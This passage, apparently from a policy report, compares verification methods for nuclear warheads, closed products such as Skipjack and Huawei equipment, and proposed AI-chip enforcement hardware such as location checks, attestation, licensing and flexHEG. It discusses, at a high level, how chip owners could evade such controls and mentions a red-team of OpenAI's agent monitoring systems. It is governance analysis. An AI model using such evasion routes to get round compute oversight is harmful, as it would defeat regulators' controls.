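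Glaser and his colleagues suggested detectors that record neutrons as visible bubbles in a gel, with no electronics for either side to tamper with. Their 2014 results came from computer simulations. In 2016 a group including Glaser and Goldston reported a laboratory test of a neutron system that compared arrangements of steel and aluminum cubes. The system detected when arrangements differed, and it did not reveal the pattern when they matched.

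The privacy guarantee covers only honest hosts, because a mismatch leaves a partial picture of the difference between the two objects. That gives the host a further reason not to cheat, but an honest mistake in preparing the detectors could also expose secrets. A bigger difficulty is finding a reference warhead that both sides accept. If the reference is a fake, other fakes that match it will pass. Inspectors could reduce this risk by choosing the reference at random from missiles on alert, since a country is unlikely to keep fakes on weapons it depends on.

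### A device inside the weapon

Forden proposes putting a small identifying circuit in the warhead itself, whereas all these measurements bring equipment to it. The circuit, called a physical unclonable function, produces outputs that depend on tiny accidental differences from its manufacture. When a plant assembled the warhead, inspectors would record the circuit's outputs for a set of inputs, and they could later repeat some of those inputs to check the warhead's identity. The owner would not have that record, and the circuit would stop working after a fixed number of inputs, so that the owner could not learn its outputs and build a copy.

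The proposal would let inspectors check far more warheads, including those mounted on missiles, because they would not have to move each one to a central place for a radiation measurement. Forden uses a similar circuit to protect launch orders but keeps it separate so that the treaty partner could never reach the launch code while helping to install the identifying circuit.

In theory, that separation addresses the host's worst fear, but a government worried about a kill switch might still refuse to let a rival help assemble its warheads. The inspector, in turn, has to worry that the owner might move a genuine circuit into a fake warhead. Forden also says researchers need to establish whether such circuits stay stable over a weapon's life, which may be several decades.

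### What treaties have actually used

| Method | Furthest stage reached | Used to verify a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Signed sensor data | Routine operation | Yes, in IAEA safeguards; also in the test-ban network, although that treaty is not in force |
| Simple neutron detector, no information barrier | Routine inspections | Yes, in U.S.-Russian missile treaties |
| Trilateral Initiative's attribute measurement | Demonstrations with plutonium | No |
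| UK-Norway information barrier | Joint exercises with a substitute source | No |
| Kütt and Glaser's 6502 system | Laboratory prototype | No |
| Zero-knowledge neutron comparison | Laboratory test with metal cubes | No |
| Forden's identifying circuit | Proposal | No |

States accepted digitally signed data most easily. The international network that monitors for nuclear tests uses digital signatures, and so do IAEA surveillance cameras at civilian nuclear sites. In both cases the host can see what the equipment is recording, and the inspector mainly needs to know that nobody has altered the data.

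The neutron detectors succeeded because the checks they were used for revealed little secret information. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors used them to tell a permitted Soviet missile from a banned one inside its canister. Under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, inspectors could use them to confirm the host's declaration that an object was non-nuclear. A reading of no unusual radiation reveals nothing about how a warhead works. New START expired in February 2026 without any agreement that would have required an information barrier.

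No treaty has yet required inspectors to authenticate individual warheads, so the absence of the more advanced methods from treaties is not evidence that they fail. But without treaty use, no government has had to accept an unwelcome result from these methods or had a serious incentive to corrupt the equipment.

In 2025 the *South China Morning Post* reported that scientists at the China Institute of Atomic Energy had used simulated examples to develop a neural network that distinguishes real warhead components from fakes. A plastic wall with hundreds of holes would scramble the neutron pattern to hide the warhead's shape. China's interest matters because most of the earlier work came from the United States, Russia and Europe. But a neural network is an awkward choice for this job, because a foreign inspector would find it much harder to check for a hidden rule than the short program on Kütt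 and Glaser's 6502.

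## Closed civilian products that outsiders were allowed to examine

Governments have rarely had to rely on a rival's secret device, but ordinary buyers constantly rely on closed products such as phones, bank cards and network equipment. Sellers and officials sometimes try to reassure buyers by letting chosen outsiders examine the product. The American government did this in 1993 for a secret cipher, Britain has done it since 2010 for Chinese telecommunications equipment, and manufacturers of many security products do it routinely by paying for certification.

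| Arrangement | Who chose the examiners | What they saw | What the public could read | Whether people believed the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipjack panel, 1993 | The U.S. government | The whole cipher, and briefings on the system around it | The panel's conclusions, but not the cipher | Critics stayed suspicious; later analysis supported the panel |
| Huawei center, since 2010 | Huawei and a British intelligence agency | Source code and equipment | Annual reports, apparently until 2021 | Ministers believed it and still banned Huawei from 5G |
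| Certification laboratories | The manufacturer, from an approved list | Documents and the product, sometimes source code | A certificate and a short report | Many buyers require certificates; security researchers are warier |

### The Skipjack panel

In April 1993 President Bill Clinton announced a plan for encrypting telephone calls and other communications while letting police listen in with legal authority. The plan centered on the Clipper chip, which used Skipjack, a secret cipher from the National Security Agency (NSA). Each chip had its own key, split into two parts that would be held by separate escrow agents. Every encrypted call began with a block of data called the law enforcement access field. Police who intercepted a call could decrypt it using this field and both parts of the key.

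Clinton directed that respected outside experts be allowed to study the Skipjack cipher and report publicly on it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited 11 people, on condition that they obtain a security clearance and keep the cipher's workings secret. Six declined. The five who accepted included Ernest Brickell, who worked at Sandia, and David Maher, who was helping AT&T put the chip into a telephone device. Like the cleared outsiders who reviewed nuclear weapons, the panelists were picked by the government and accepted its terms, so a skeptic had some reason to discount a favorable verdict.

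The panel had very good access to the cipher. According to *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993), Skipjack's designer explained every feature to the panel, and the head of the NSA's evaluation team described how his people had tried to break the cipher. The main constraint was time, since the panel first met on June 21 and dated its report July 28. A full evaluation would have taken many years of work, so the members mostly reviewed the NSA's own process. They also ran some tests of their own on an NSA supercomputer, with help from the agency's staff.

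The outside reviewers found no significant risk that anyone could break Skipjack by a shortcut instead of trying every key. Skipjack's keys had 80 bits, 24 more than those of DES, the standard civilian cipher of the time, so an attacker would have about 17 million (2^24) times as many keys to try. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, it would take 24 × 1.5 = 36 years for breaking Skipjack to cost what breaking DES cost in 1993.

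The panel also concluded that Skipjack's strength did not depend on secrecy, so the cipher satisfied Kerckhoffs's principle. The government kept Skipjack secret partly because it used classified design techniques. Secrecy also kept others from building devices that used the cipher without a working access field, which the government needed to listen to calls.

Matt Blaze, a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, examined the access field. He recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) that the NSA gave him samples of a related device and, to his surprise, agreed to let him publish his results. He knew much less about the classified design than the panel did, but he could choose what to investigate. In 1994 he found that a user could make the access field useless to police and still have the cipher's protection.

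The panel had not made a mistake, because its favorable verdict covered only the cipher. The NSA had briefed the panel on the access field, but the members had postponed judging the wider system until a final report, which does not appear to have been published. They had also warned that the security of a call depended on every part of that system. But someone who heard only that independent experts had approved the secret part of Clipper could easily think they had approved all of it. The verdict did not establish whether thieves could steal keys from the escrow agents, which callers needed to know, or whether criminals could evade the access field, which police needed to know.

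NIST (1994) replied to Blaze that the "basic design objective" had been met, because users got secure communications and police could still carry out lawful wiretaps. That was a reasonable description of users who left the access field alone, but it was much less reassuring about criminals, who had the most reason to tamper with the field.

Critics still asked why anyone should trust an unpublished cipher that the NSA had designed in secret. AT&T was the only company that made a full product with the escrow system, and the government had promised to buy many of the devices. The product sold poorly, but that is weak evidence of what people thought of the panel. Blaze believes the system would have failed even without the flaw he found, because it required special hardware just as software encryption was becoming almost free.

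A better test of the verdict came on June 24, 1998, when the government published Skipjack. After a week's work, Biham, Biryukov and colleagues reported an attack on a version that lacked just three of the cipher's 320 XOR operations (simple steps for combining bits) (*Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-3XOR in 2^20 time using 2^9 chosen plaintexts*, 1998). Three members of the group later broke a version with 31 of the 32 rounds, but not the full cipher, so the panel's verdict held up. Still, outsiders quickly learned from the published design how small a change would make the cipher weak, which they could not have learned from the panel's report.

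### The Huawei center in Britain

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) has had more than a decade to examine a changing range of products, while the Skipjack panel had five weeks to examine one cipher. The centre opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 because the British government was worried about the role of Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer, in Britain's telephone and data networks.

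Huawei owns the center, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) directs its work. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. In November 2020, after American trade sanctions had disrupted the center's work, Huawei moved it into a separate company, which Huawei still indirectly owned.

The center had 39 staff at the end of 2020, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021). Staff need the same level of clearance as members of the British intelligence services, and new recruits work under escort until they get it, which usually takes about six months. GCHQ leads the appointment of senior staff, and the NCSC is supposed to have sole discretion over which products the center examines. In 2020 a contractual matter limited that discretion, and the board objected.

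The government set up the oversight board in 2014. The head of the NCSC chairs it, and a senior Huawei executive is the deputy chair. Other members have come from Huawei's British business, the center, government departments, and the operators BT and Vodafone. The board works by consensus, but GCHQ can make the final decision if members disagree.

The accounting firm Ernst & Young checks each year whether the center can operate independently of Huawei's headquarters. For 2020 its auditors noted that six of the nine pieces of hardware the center had requested arrived late, and that Huawei had been slow to renew the letter authorizing the center's director to run it. The board decided that neither problem had harmed the work. The auditors do not judge the quality of the center's technical work, which the NCSC reviews.

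Huawei owned the laboratory that investigated it, which was an obvious conflict of interest. But because the laboratory was its own, Huawei was willing to let it hold all of the company's source code. The board's reports were critical, and its members approved them unanimously. Those members included Huawei executives, which makes the criticism easier to believe than praise would have been.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's assessment became less favorable as the center learned more. Its *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) concluded that the risks to national security "have been sufficiently mitigated". A year later, in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*, the board could give "only limited assurance" of that.

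The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) kept the lower rating because Huawei had made no material progress. The center had completed 39 product evaluations in 2018 and told operators about several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues. Some were serious faults it had already reported in earlier versions of the products. The NCSC blamed poor engineering and did not think the Chinese state had caused the defects. It could offer even limited assurance only because the center's work had made the defects fairly well understood.

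### Matching the code to the product

The center could provide only limited assurance, partly because it could not be sure it was reading the right code. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and software tools turn it into a binary, the version that a machine runs. If the manufacturer builds the product it ships from different source code or with altered tools, the reviewers' findings may not apply to that product.

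To rule this out, the center tries to build the binary from the source code it has reviewed and compares the result with the binary in British networks. This works only if the same source code and tools reliably produce an equivalent binary. Huawei's often did not. Its build machines contained leftover code from earlier work, and some of its outdated tools could produce different results from the same input. By early 2019 Huawei had managed a repeatable build of one broadband product, but no British operator could install that version because it was incompatible with the rest of their equipment.

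Progress was better in 2020, when Huawei supplied eight product builds that met the NCSC's expectations. It also promised to provide matching code for every official release of the network products it sold in Britain from that December. But the HCSEC Oversight Board saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software that year. A match proves only that the reviewers read the code from which the product was built. That code can still be full of faults, and the chips that run it can still contain hidden changes.

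### What the government did with the verdict

The board decided that neither its 2019 report nor its 2021 report on the center's findings needed a confidential annex, so British citizens could read its full assessment. But they could not find out which equipment the center had checked. In 2019 the government told a member of Parliament that this information was commercially sensitive, according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Cabinet Office*.

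Huawei did not dispute the findings. Its *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* presented them as proof that the arrangement was "working properly", and the NCSC had said much the same. The center was finding faults, but operators also needed Huawei to fix them.

In July 2020 the UK government decided to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G mobile networks. The government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022) records that 35 operators received formal orders in October 2022 to finish the removal by the end of 2027. Its *Designated Vendor Direction under section 105Z1 of the Communications Act 2003* cites the board's reports as evidence of poor engineering, so ministers evidently believed the center.

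They also had concerns that the center could not have settled. Chinese law could require Huawei or its employees to act against Britain, and reviewing Huawei's current code cannot show what the Chinese government will demand later. American sanctions had also forced Huawei to make chips and other equipment with "unknown and untested tools". The British government thought this would make adequate assurance much harder and perhaps impossible. The center's years of experience with Huawei's older products were of limited help once Huawei had changed how it made its equipment.

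The center still has a role, at least formally. Huawei equipment remains legal in some British networks, including fixed fiber networks. Since April 2023, the 2022 order has required operators to have that equipment evaluated. The center normally does the evaluation, but ministers can choose another arrangement.

The June 2021 report appears to be the last one the government has published, so it is hard to tell how well the center now works. Nearly two years after that report, City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* cited a *Telegraph* story that Nadine Dorries had decided, while culture secretary, to withhold the next one. The work in Banbury was continuing, but it was unclear whether anyone was still writing annual reports.

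British policy may become less open in other ways. In August 2026 the government proposed powers to ban risky suppliers from sectors such as energy, water and health (Martin 2026, *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*). Ministers would not have to name the supplier publicly.

### Common Criteria and FIPS 140-3

Few products are examined by a presidential panel or a dedicated laboratory. More often, the manufacturer pays to have its product certified under a published standard. The best-known general standard is the Common Criteria, which covers products from smart cards to network equipment. The manufacturer writes a security target, which lists what the product should protect, against which threats and under what assumptions. It then hires a laboratory approved by a national authority. The laboratory checks the design documents, tests the product and looks for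 weaknesses, and the authority reviews the laboratory's work before issuing a certificate.

Certificates often include an assurance level from 1 to 7. A higher level means the laboratory examined the product more thoroughly, not that the product necessarily protects against more threats. At the higher levels, examiners also read source code or detailed hardware designs.

The Common Criteria include a generally accepted way to describe an attacker, which the American nuclear departments still lacked in 1989. Examiners score a possible attack by the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment it would require. These scores depend partly on judgment and do not give the probability of a break-in, but they let two laboratories compare their results and let a buyer ask what kind of attacker a product is supposed to resist.

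FIPS 140-3, an American government standard, is narrower and covers only cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that hold keys and encrypt data. Laboratories check that a module uses approved algorithms correctly, controls who can use it and tests itself for errors. The standard has four levels, and the higher ones require hardware that shows signs of tampering or reacts to it, for example by erasing its keys. The manufacturer again pays the laboratory, and NIST and its Canadian counterpart review the results.

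A laboratory paid by manufacturers has a reason to be lenient, because a manufacturer can take its next product to a competing laboratory. The government review limits this problem, but the reviewers rely heavily on the laboratory's evidence. Under both standards, a certificate applies only to particular versions and configurations. A manufacturer that fixes a flaw may therefore have to get the new version approved, and until then its customers must choose between the certified product and the repaired one.

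The public usually gets a short report or a description of the product's security features, while the laboratory's detailed findings stay with the manufacturer and the authority. OpenAI recently made a similar arrangement when it let two outside researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, see its internal code and documents and interview about a dozen staff over three weeks. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) is the published account, but the researchers' 61-page report was internal and went to OpenAI's researchers and security staff.

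Several products have failed after being certified, in some cases because of a flaw outside the part that the laboratory had tested. In 2010 the German security firm SySS showed that it could open encrypted USB drives from several manufacturers without the owner's password. The drives had certificates under FIPS 140-2, the predecessor of the current standard. NIST replied that the flaw appeared to be in the software that authorized decryption, not in the module it had certified.

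Laboratories have also missed flaws in the parts they did test. In 2017 a team led by researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found that a widely used software library from the chipmaker Infineon generated weak keys. They found this by studying large numbers of keys, without access to the library's code. Affected products included devices certified under both the Common Criteria and FIPS 140-2. Estonia had to suspend the electronic certificates on about 760,000 identity cards.

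In 2024, Thomas Roche of NinjaLab, a French security company, revealed another Infineon flaw. He showed that an expert with physical access to certain devices and suitable laboratory equipment could extract a secret key. By his count, the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels. Those evaluations were not independent, because laboratories with similar methods were checking products that shared the same code. If they had been independent and equally likely to find the flaw, 80 failures would have ruled out a chance above about 4 percent per evaluation. One affected product was the YubiKey, a small device for logging in securely. Its manufacturer fixed the flaw in new YubiKeys but could not update those it had already sold.

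Governments also limit how far they trust one another's certificates. About 30 countries have agreed to recognize Common Criteria certificates, but the agreement generally covers only the lower assurance levels and evaluations based on jointly agreed requirements. European countries have separate arrangements for the higher levels. Neither China nor Russia has joined the wider agreement.

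## Enforcement hardware for AI and who would have to trust it

AI enforcement hardware would restrict its owner, who might gain a great deal by defeating it, whereas a bank card or a YubiKey protects the person who carries it. Governments might be able to enforce rules through hardware because training the largest AI models takes many thousands of specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and one American company, Nvidia, designs most of them. Governments can count chips, which they cannot do with copies of a program. They can also find out where the chips are and, in principle, have a rule built into them.

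Researchers have proposed chips that would report their location, attest to the work they did, limit their links to other chips, stop working unless their license is renewed, or run only code that has a valid proof. Chips already on sale can help verify their own location and which software they have loaded, but most of the other features are still only proposals.

### Reporting a chip's location

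Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a software tool introduced in 2025, helps customers verify the identity and location of their GPUs. Before the location technology was released, Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) described it as an optional update. It would use the GPUs' confidential-computing features, which shield data and software inside the chip from the rest of the machine. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. The tool then covered more than 100,000 GPUs, a small share of the millions Nvidia sells each year.

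Fleet Intelligence judges location from data about the server and from delays in communication, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Delay is useful evidence because no signal travels faster than light. Suppose a trusted server sends a chip a fresh question and receives the chip's signed answer after a time *t*. If *c* is the speed of light, the chip's distance *d* from the server cannot exceed

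*d* = *ct*/2

A chip that answers a server within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometers of it. If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be on the Chinese mainland, which is more than 2,000 kilometers away. An answer that takes 20 milliseconds is inconclusive, because the chip could be up to 3,000 kilometers away or could be nearby on a busy network. The owner can delay an answer but cannot make it arrive early, so this method can prove that a chip is near a server but not that it is far from one. Someone who extracts the chip's signing key can defeat even that proof by answering from another machine.

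A chip's location also does not show who is using it. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on December 3, 2026, chairman Tim Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Those chips could pass every location check. The Commerce Department had addressed this in November by requiring licenses to export advanced chips to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

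### Attesting what a chip did

In attestation, a chip signs a statement about its own identity and the software it has loaded. Nvidia has sold GPUs that can do this since the H100, which it announced in 2022. A bank that rents a GPU can use attestation to check that the chip is genuine and properly configured before sending it private data.

A regulator would also want to know whether the chips had trained a large undeclared model. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to find out in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally store a short fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Inspectors would later use the developer's record of the training run to repeat parts of it and check whether they got the same fingerprints. A fingerprint that matched no declared run would be evidence of secret training. Shavit and two colleagues tested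 related checks on small language models the same year, but in software and without a chip owner trying to cheat.

Researchers with physical access to current confidential-computing hardware have broken its protection. Intel and AMD, which make the main processors in many AI servers, have said these products are not designed to stop such attacks. That is reasonable for a product that mainly protects cloud customers from remote attackers and other people's software, but it is a serious gap for enforcement, because the likely attacker owns the data center and has physical access to the hardware.

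### Limiting links and requiring licenses

Training a large model requires chips to exchange data quickly, so a regulator could limit training by restricting the connections between chips. In *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, proposed a "fixed set", in which each chip would communicate at high speed only with a preset group of others. A customer could buy many small groups for ordinary work but could not easily combine them to train a leading model.

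Nvidia has sold a much cruder version. In 2022 it offered Chinese customers the A800, whose links to other chips ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600, to comply with American export rules. The speed was set at the factory, and buyers could still connect as many chips as they liked. The United States extended the rules to the A800 the following year.

A renewable license would be the closest equivalent to a PAL. Under "offline licensing", a chip would do a set amount of work and then stop until its owner entered a new license, signed by a regulator. The owner could deliver the license as a file, so the chip would not need an internet connection. James Petrie argued in 2024 that a firmware update might add a basic form of this to existing chips such as the H100. He acknowledged that it would be open to physical attacks, but thought these might be expensive and hard to repeat reliably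 on thousands of chips.

Intel has sold server processors with extra functions that customers unlock by buying a certificate, so the basic mechanism has already been used commercially. But a government that defeats a license on an AI chip might gain a military advantage, which is a stronger motive than the money a customer saves by defeating a paid feature. Licensing also creates the nuclear engineers' second problem, denial of authorized use, because whoever issues the licenses can stop every chip that depends on them by not issuing new ones.

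### Running only code with a proof

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed a stricter control in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). A chip would hold a rule written in mathematical form. Any program sent to the chip would have to come with a proof that it obeys the rule. The chip would check each step of the proof and refuse to run the program if a step was missing or wrong.

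Tegmark and Omohundro built on "proof-carrying code", which George Necula and Peter Lee developed in the 1990s so that a computer could safely run programs from strangers. Checking a proof is mechanical, even if finding it took enormous effort. A program that checks proofs in a simple logical system can be a few hundred lines long. Rival governments could each examine those lines, so they would not have to trust the developer or the AI system that wrote the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to do most of the work of finding proofs.

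A proof covers only the statement proved. Programmers can state precisely that a program will stop after a certain number of operations, or that it will send data only to certain chips. Nobody has an equally precise definition of "will not help anyone make a weapon", and if the definition is wrong, the chip will enforce the wrong rule. The proof also assumes that the circuits work as designed. Even if the checker is perfect, the hardware around it has to resist tampering, because an owner who bypassed the checker could run programs without a proof.

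### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

In a series of three reports in 2025, Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple combined several of these functions in a design called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. A "guarantee processor" beside the AI chip would monitor how the owner used the chip and check whether that use followed agreed rules. A secure enclosure around both would protect them from tampering.

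The technical report compares options ranging from firmware changes to custom hardware. It concentrates on an "interlock", which would give the guarantee processor direct access to the data moving in and out of the AI chip. This is stronger than relying on the chip's own reports, because the guarantee processor would see the data and not just a summary, but a buyer would worry about it more for the same reason. To address this, the designers propose that the processor check the data on site and reveal only the result, much like an information barrier in a warhead inspection. They also want outsiders to be able to audit the processor's design, whereas the Energy Department keeps the equivalent information about nuclear locks in Sigma 15.

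The report on international uses describes two kinds of agreement. In one, the hardware helps states verify each other's claims, and governments decide how to respond. In the other, the hardware enforces shared rules automatically, and the parties change the rules by sending cryptographically signed updates. Being able to change the rules is valuable because nobody knows which AI rules will make sense in five years. But a chip that accepts new rules can also accept bad ones, so it matters a great deal whose signatures an update needs. The designers discuss safeguards against abuse of this power, but they can't settle who should hold it through engineering.

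They thought such hardware could be deployed by 2027. As that date approaches, neither Nvidia's announced program nor the American bill closest to passage calls for anything that ambitious.

| Function | Example | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report location | Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | In use on more than 100,000 GPUs |
| Attest work done | Shavit's training records | Related checks tested in software; chips on sale can attest only their identity and loaded software |
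| Limit links | RAND's "fixed set" | Proposal; Nvidia has sold chips with permanently slower links |
| Require a license | Petrie's firmware design | Proposal; Intel has sold processors with paid features to unlock |
| Check a proof before running code | Tegmark and Omohundro's hardware | Proposal |
| Enforce changeable rules | flexHEG | Published designs |

### The Chip Security Act

The American bill, as introduced in the Senate in May 2025, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require "location verification" on covered chips (US Congress). Later versions were looser. A July 2025 draft amendment published by the House Rules Committee defined "chip security mechanism" broadly enough to include periodic visits to a customer's site and certifications by American companies, as well as location checks based on signal delay. The June 28, 2026, version (House Rules Committee, 2026) allows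 a year and requires a mechanism that enables "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted a chip.

A law about chip security might therefore lead to no new hardware. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the Commerce Department could choose among the mechanisms, and that "periodic" inspections need not be random. A smuggler who knows the inspection date can have the right chips in the building that day. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the point about surprise is sound, and it applied to nuclear units too.

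The bill could also lead to more demanding controls. PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, a summary of one version, describes a second stage in which the Commerce and Defense Departments would spend up to a year studying tamper prevention, workload verification and other measures. If the Commerce Department found extra measures appropriate, it could require them within another two years. Congress would get an unclassified report, possibly with a classified annex. Any weaknesses in the chips would probably be described in the annex, so the public might learn which methods officials had considered but not how well they worked.

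Supporters and opponents disagree about whether the bill would create a kill switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign document supporting the bill, claims that the text "explicitly forbids" such mechanisms. But the clause it quotes provides only that nobody may read the bill as *requiring* a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The clause stops the Commerce Department from using this law to demand a kill switch, but a suspicious foreign buyer will notice that it does not stop a manufacturer from adding one.

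The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law opposes the bill because it could introduce new vulnerabilities, and doubts that location checks would work reliably at scale. It compares the proposal to the Clipper chip. The flaw Matt Blaze found in that chip in 1994 let users escape the wiretap, though the Center describes it as one that let people in through the backdoor. The comparison is still useful, mainly as a warning that owners will find ways around a control.

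In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. He said they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for confirmation. Nvidia's decision two weeks later to require Fleet Intelligence makes his account more believable, at least for the simpler tracking methods.

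The bill was close to passage in early December 2026. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on December 3 Scott became the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to attach the bill and two other export-control bills to the annual defense bill. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

### Nvidia's objection and China's suspicion

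On July 31, 2025, less than three months after the Senate bill appeared, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The agency cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. It also said that American experts, whom it did not name, had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. It published no evidence of a backdoor, and Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

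Five days later David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, published a statement titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that a secret control built into a chip would be a weakness that hackers and hostile states could exploit, and he also used the Clipper chip as his example. He distinguished such controls from optional software that the user manages, like the feature that finds a lost phone.

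Fleet Intelligence roughly fits that distinction. When Nvidia released the location software in December 2025, it said the software contained no kill switch, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025). Martin reports that the tool is open source, so customers can read the program they install. They cannot read the chip's firmware in the same way, and a hidden switch would more likely be there. The tool has also become less optional, because an overseas neocloud that refuses it may now have trouble getting chips. One American reseller told Martin that his company would adopt it if that helped customers get approval.

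China's behavior since 2025 leaves unclear how much it believes its own accusation. The investment site Parameter reports that Beijing warned Nvidia against adding vulnerabilities after American prosecutors exposed a large smuggling operation and the company's location software became public. It also reports that officials had blocked Chinese technology companies from buying Nvidia hardware after security reviews. But in January 2026 China let three of its largest technology companies buy Nvidia's more powerful H200, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner.

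China wants to build up its own chip industry, so it would have reason to discourage purchases of Nvidia's chips even if it fully trusted the company. It also needs the computing power, so it might buy chips it distrusts. When Congress moved to add the three bills to the defense bill in July 2026, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

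Foreign buyers meanwhile had a more concrete reason for suspicion. In August 2025 Reuters reported that American officials had secretly placed tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. The trackers were in the servers and packaging, not in Nvidia's chips, and buyers who obeyed the law had little to fear from them. Still, Nvidia cannot vouch for what others add to a shipment on the way.

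### Who has to be convinced

Pakistan reportedly feared a kill switch in American nuclear locks, and a chip buyer could fear one in AI enforcement hardware. Other parties' trust in the hardware matters too.

| Party | Main fears | Why an assurance from the maker may not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Chip buyer | A hidden switch; spying on its models and data | The maker controls the firmware and can change it |
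| Rival government | A hidden switch; spying; false reports about the other side's chips | The maker has to obey its own government |
| Regulator | Evasion by the owner; false reports | The maker profits from selling to the owner |
| Public | Evasion that officials keep quiet; spying or abuse of the controls | Most people cannot examine the chip or the tests |

These fears call for conflicting designs. A regulator worried about false reports will want more detail from each chip, which gives the buyer more reason to worry about spying. A license that expires protects the regulator if a chip disappears, but the buyer sees it as a timed kill switch. Publishing the design would help reassure a rival government, although it might also help an owner cheat.

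American senators also doubt the maker. According to Hendrix, Scott asked at the hearing whether companies could be trusted with the country's most sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with his company's chips into China. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he believed that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought would divert them. He also wrote that no company could stop smuggling alone.

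### How chips differ from warheads

The U.S. government designed the first PALs for weapons it owned, and Sandia did not sell them to the troops they restrained. Enforcement hardware would restrain Nvidia's own customers. The company took in $2.4 billion from sales of less advanced chips in China in its latest reported quarter, according to Faisal. A regulator therefore has less reason to accept Nvidia's own tests than American officials had to accept Sandia's, even if Nvidia's engineers are honest.

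Custody is a bigger difference. The lock on a stolen warhead has to hold only until soldiers recover the weapon. The owner of a chip can keep it in a private laboratory for years, buy more samples and try again, so a delay of two weeks would help very little.

A physical lock on an AI chip can be much weaker than a PAL and still be useful, because an attacker would have to defeat many of them. The American stockpile held 3,748 warheads in September 2023, and the theft of a single one could be a catastrophe. Training a leading AI model takes many thousands of GPUs, so one unlocked GPU hardly matters. If a skilled technician needed one day to defeat the hardware on each chip, unlocking 10,000 chips would take 100 technicians 100 days. An operation of that size would be expensive and hard to hide.

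The advantage disappears if the flaw is in software, because chips of one model are nearly identical and an attack that works remotely on one might work on all of them the same day. A stolen update key could also let an enemy send a malicious command that disables much of a country's AI computing at once, whereas a fault in one PAL disables only one weapon.

Finally, AI chips go out of date quickly. Some nuclear locks stayed in service for decades, which gave testers plenty of time to study them, but Nvidia now releases a new generation of AI chips about once a year. Sandia's outside contractors had more than two years for their attacks. If a chip were tested for that long, at least one successor would be on the market before the testing ended. If the extra requirements in the Chip Security Act's second stage took the full three years to arrive, they would apply to chips that nobody has yet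 been able to test.

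## Ways of earning trust in AI enforcement hardware

Chip buyers, rival governments, regulators and the public have different fears about enforcement hardware, so the same evidence will not satisfy all of them. A regulator worried about smuggling may accept a secret report from an American government laboratory, but that report will not reassure a Chinese data center operator worried about a hidden switch.

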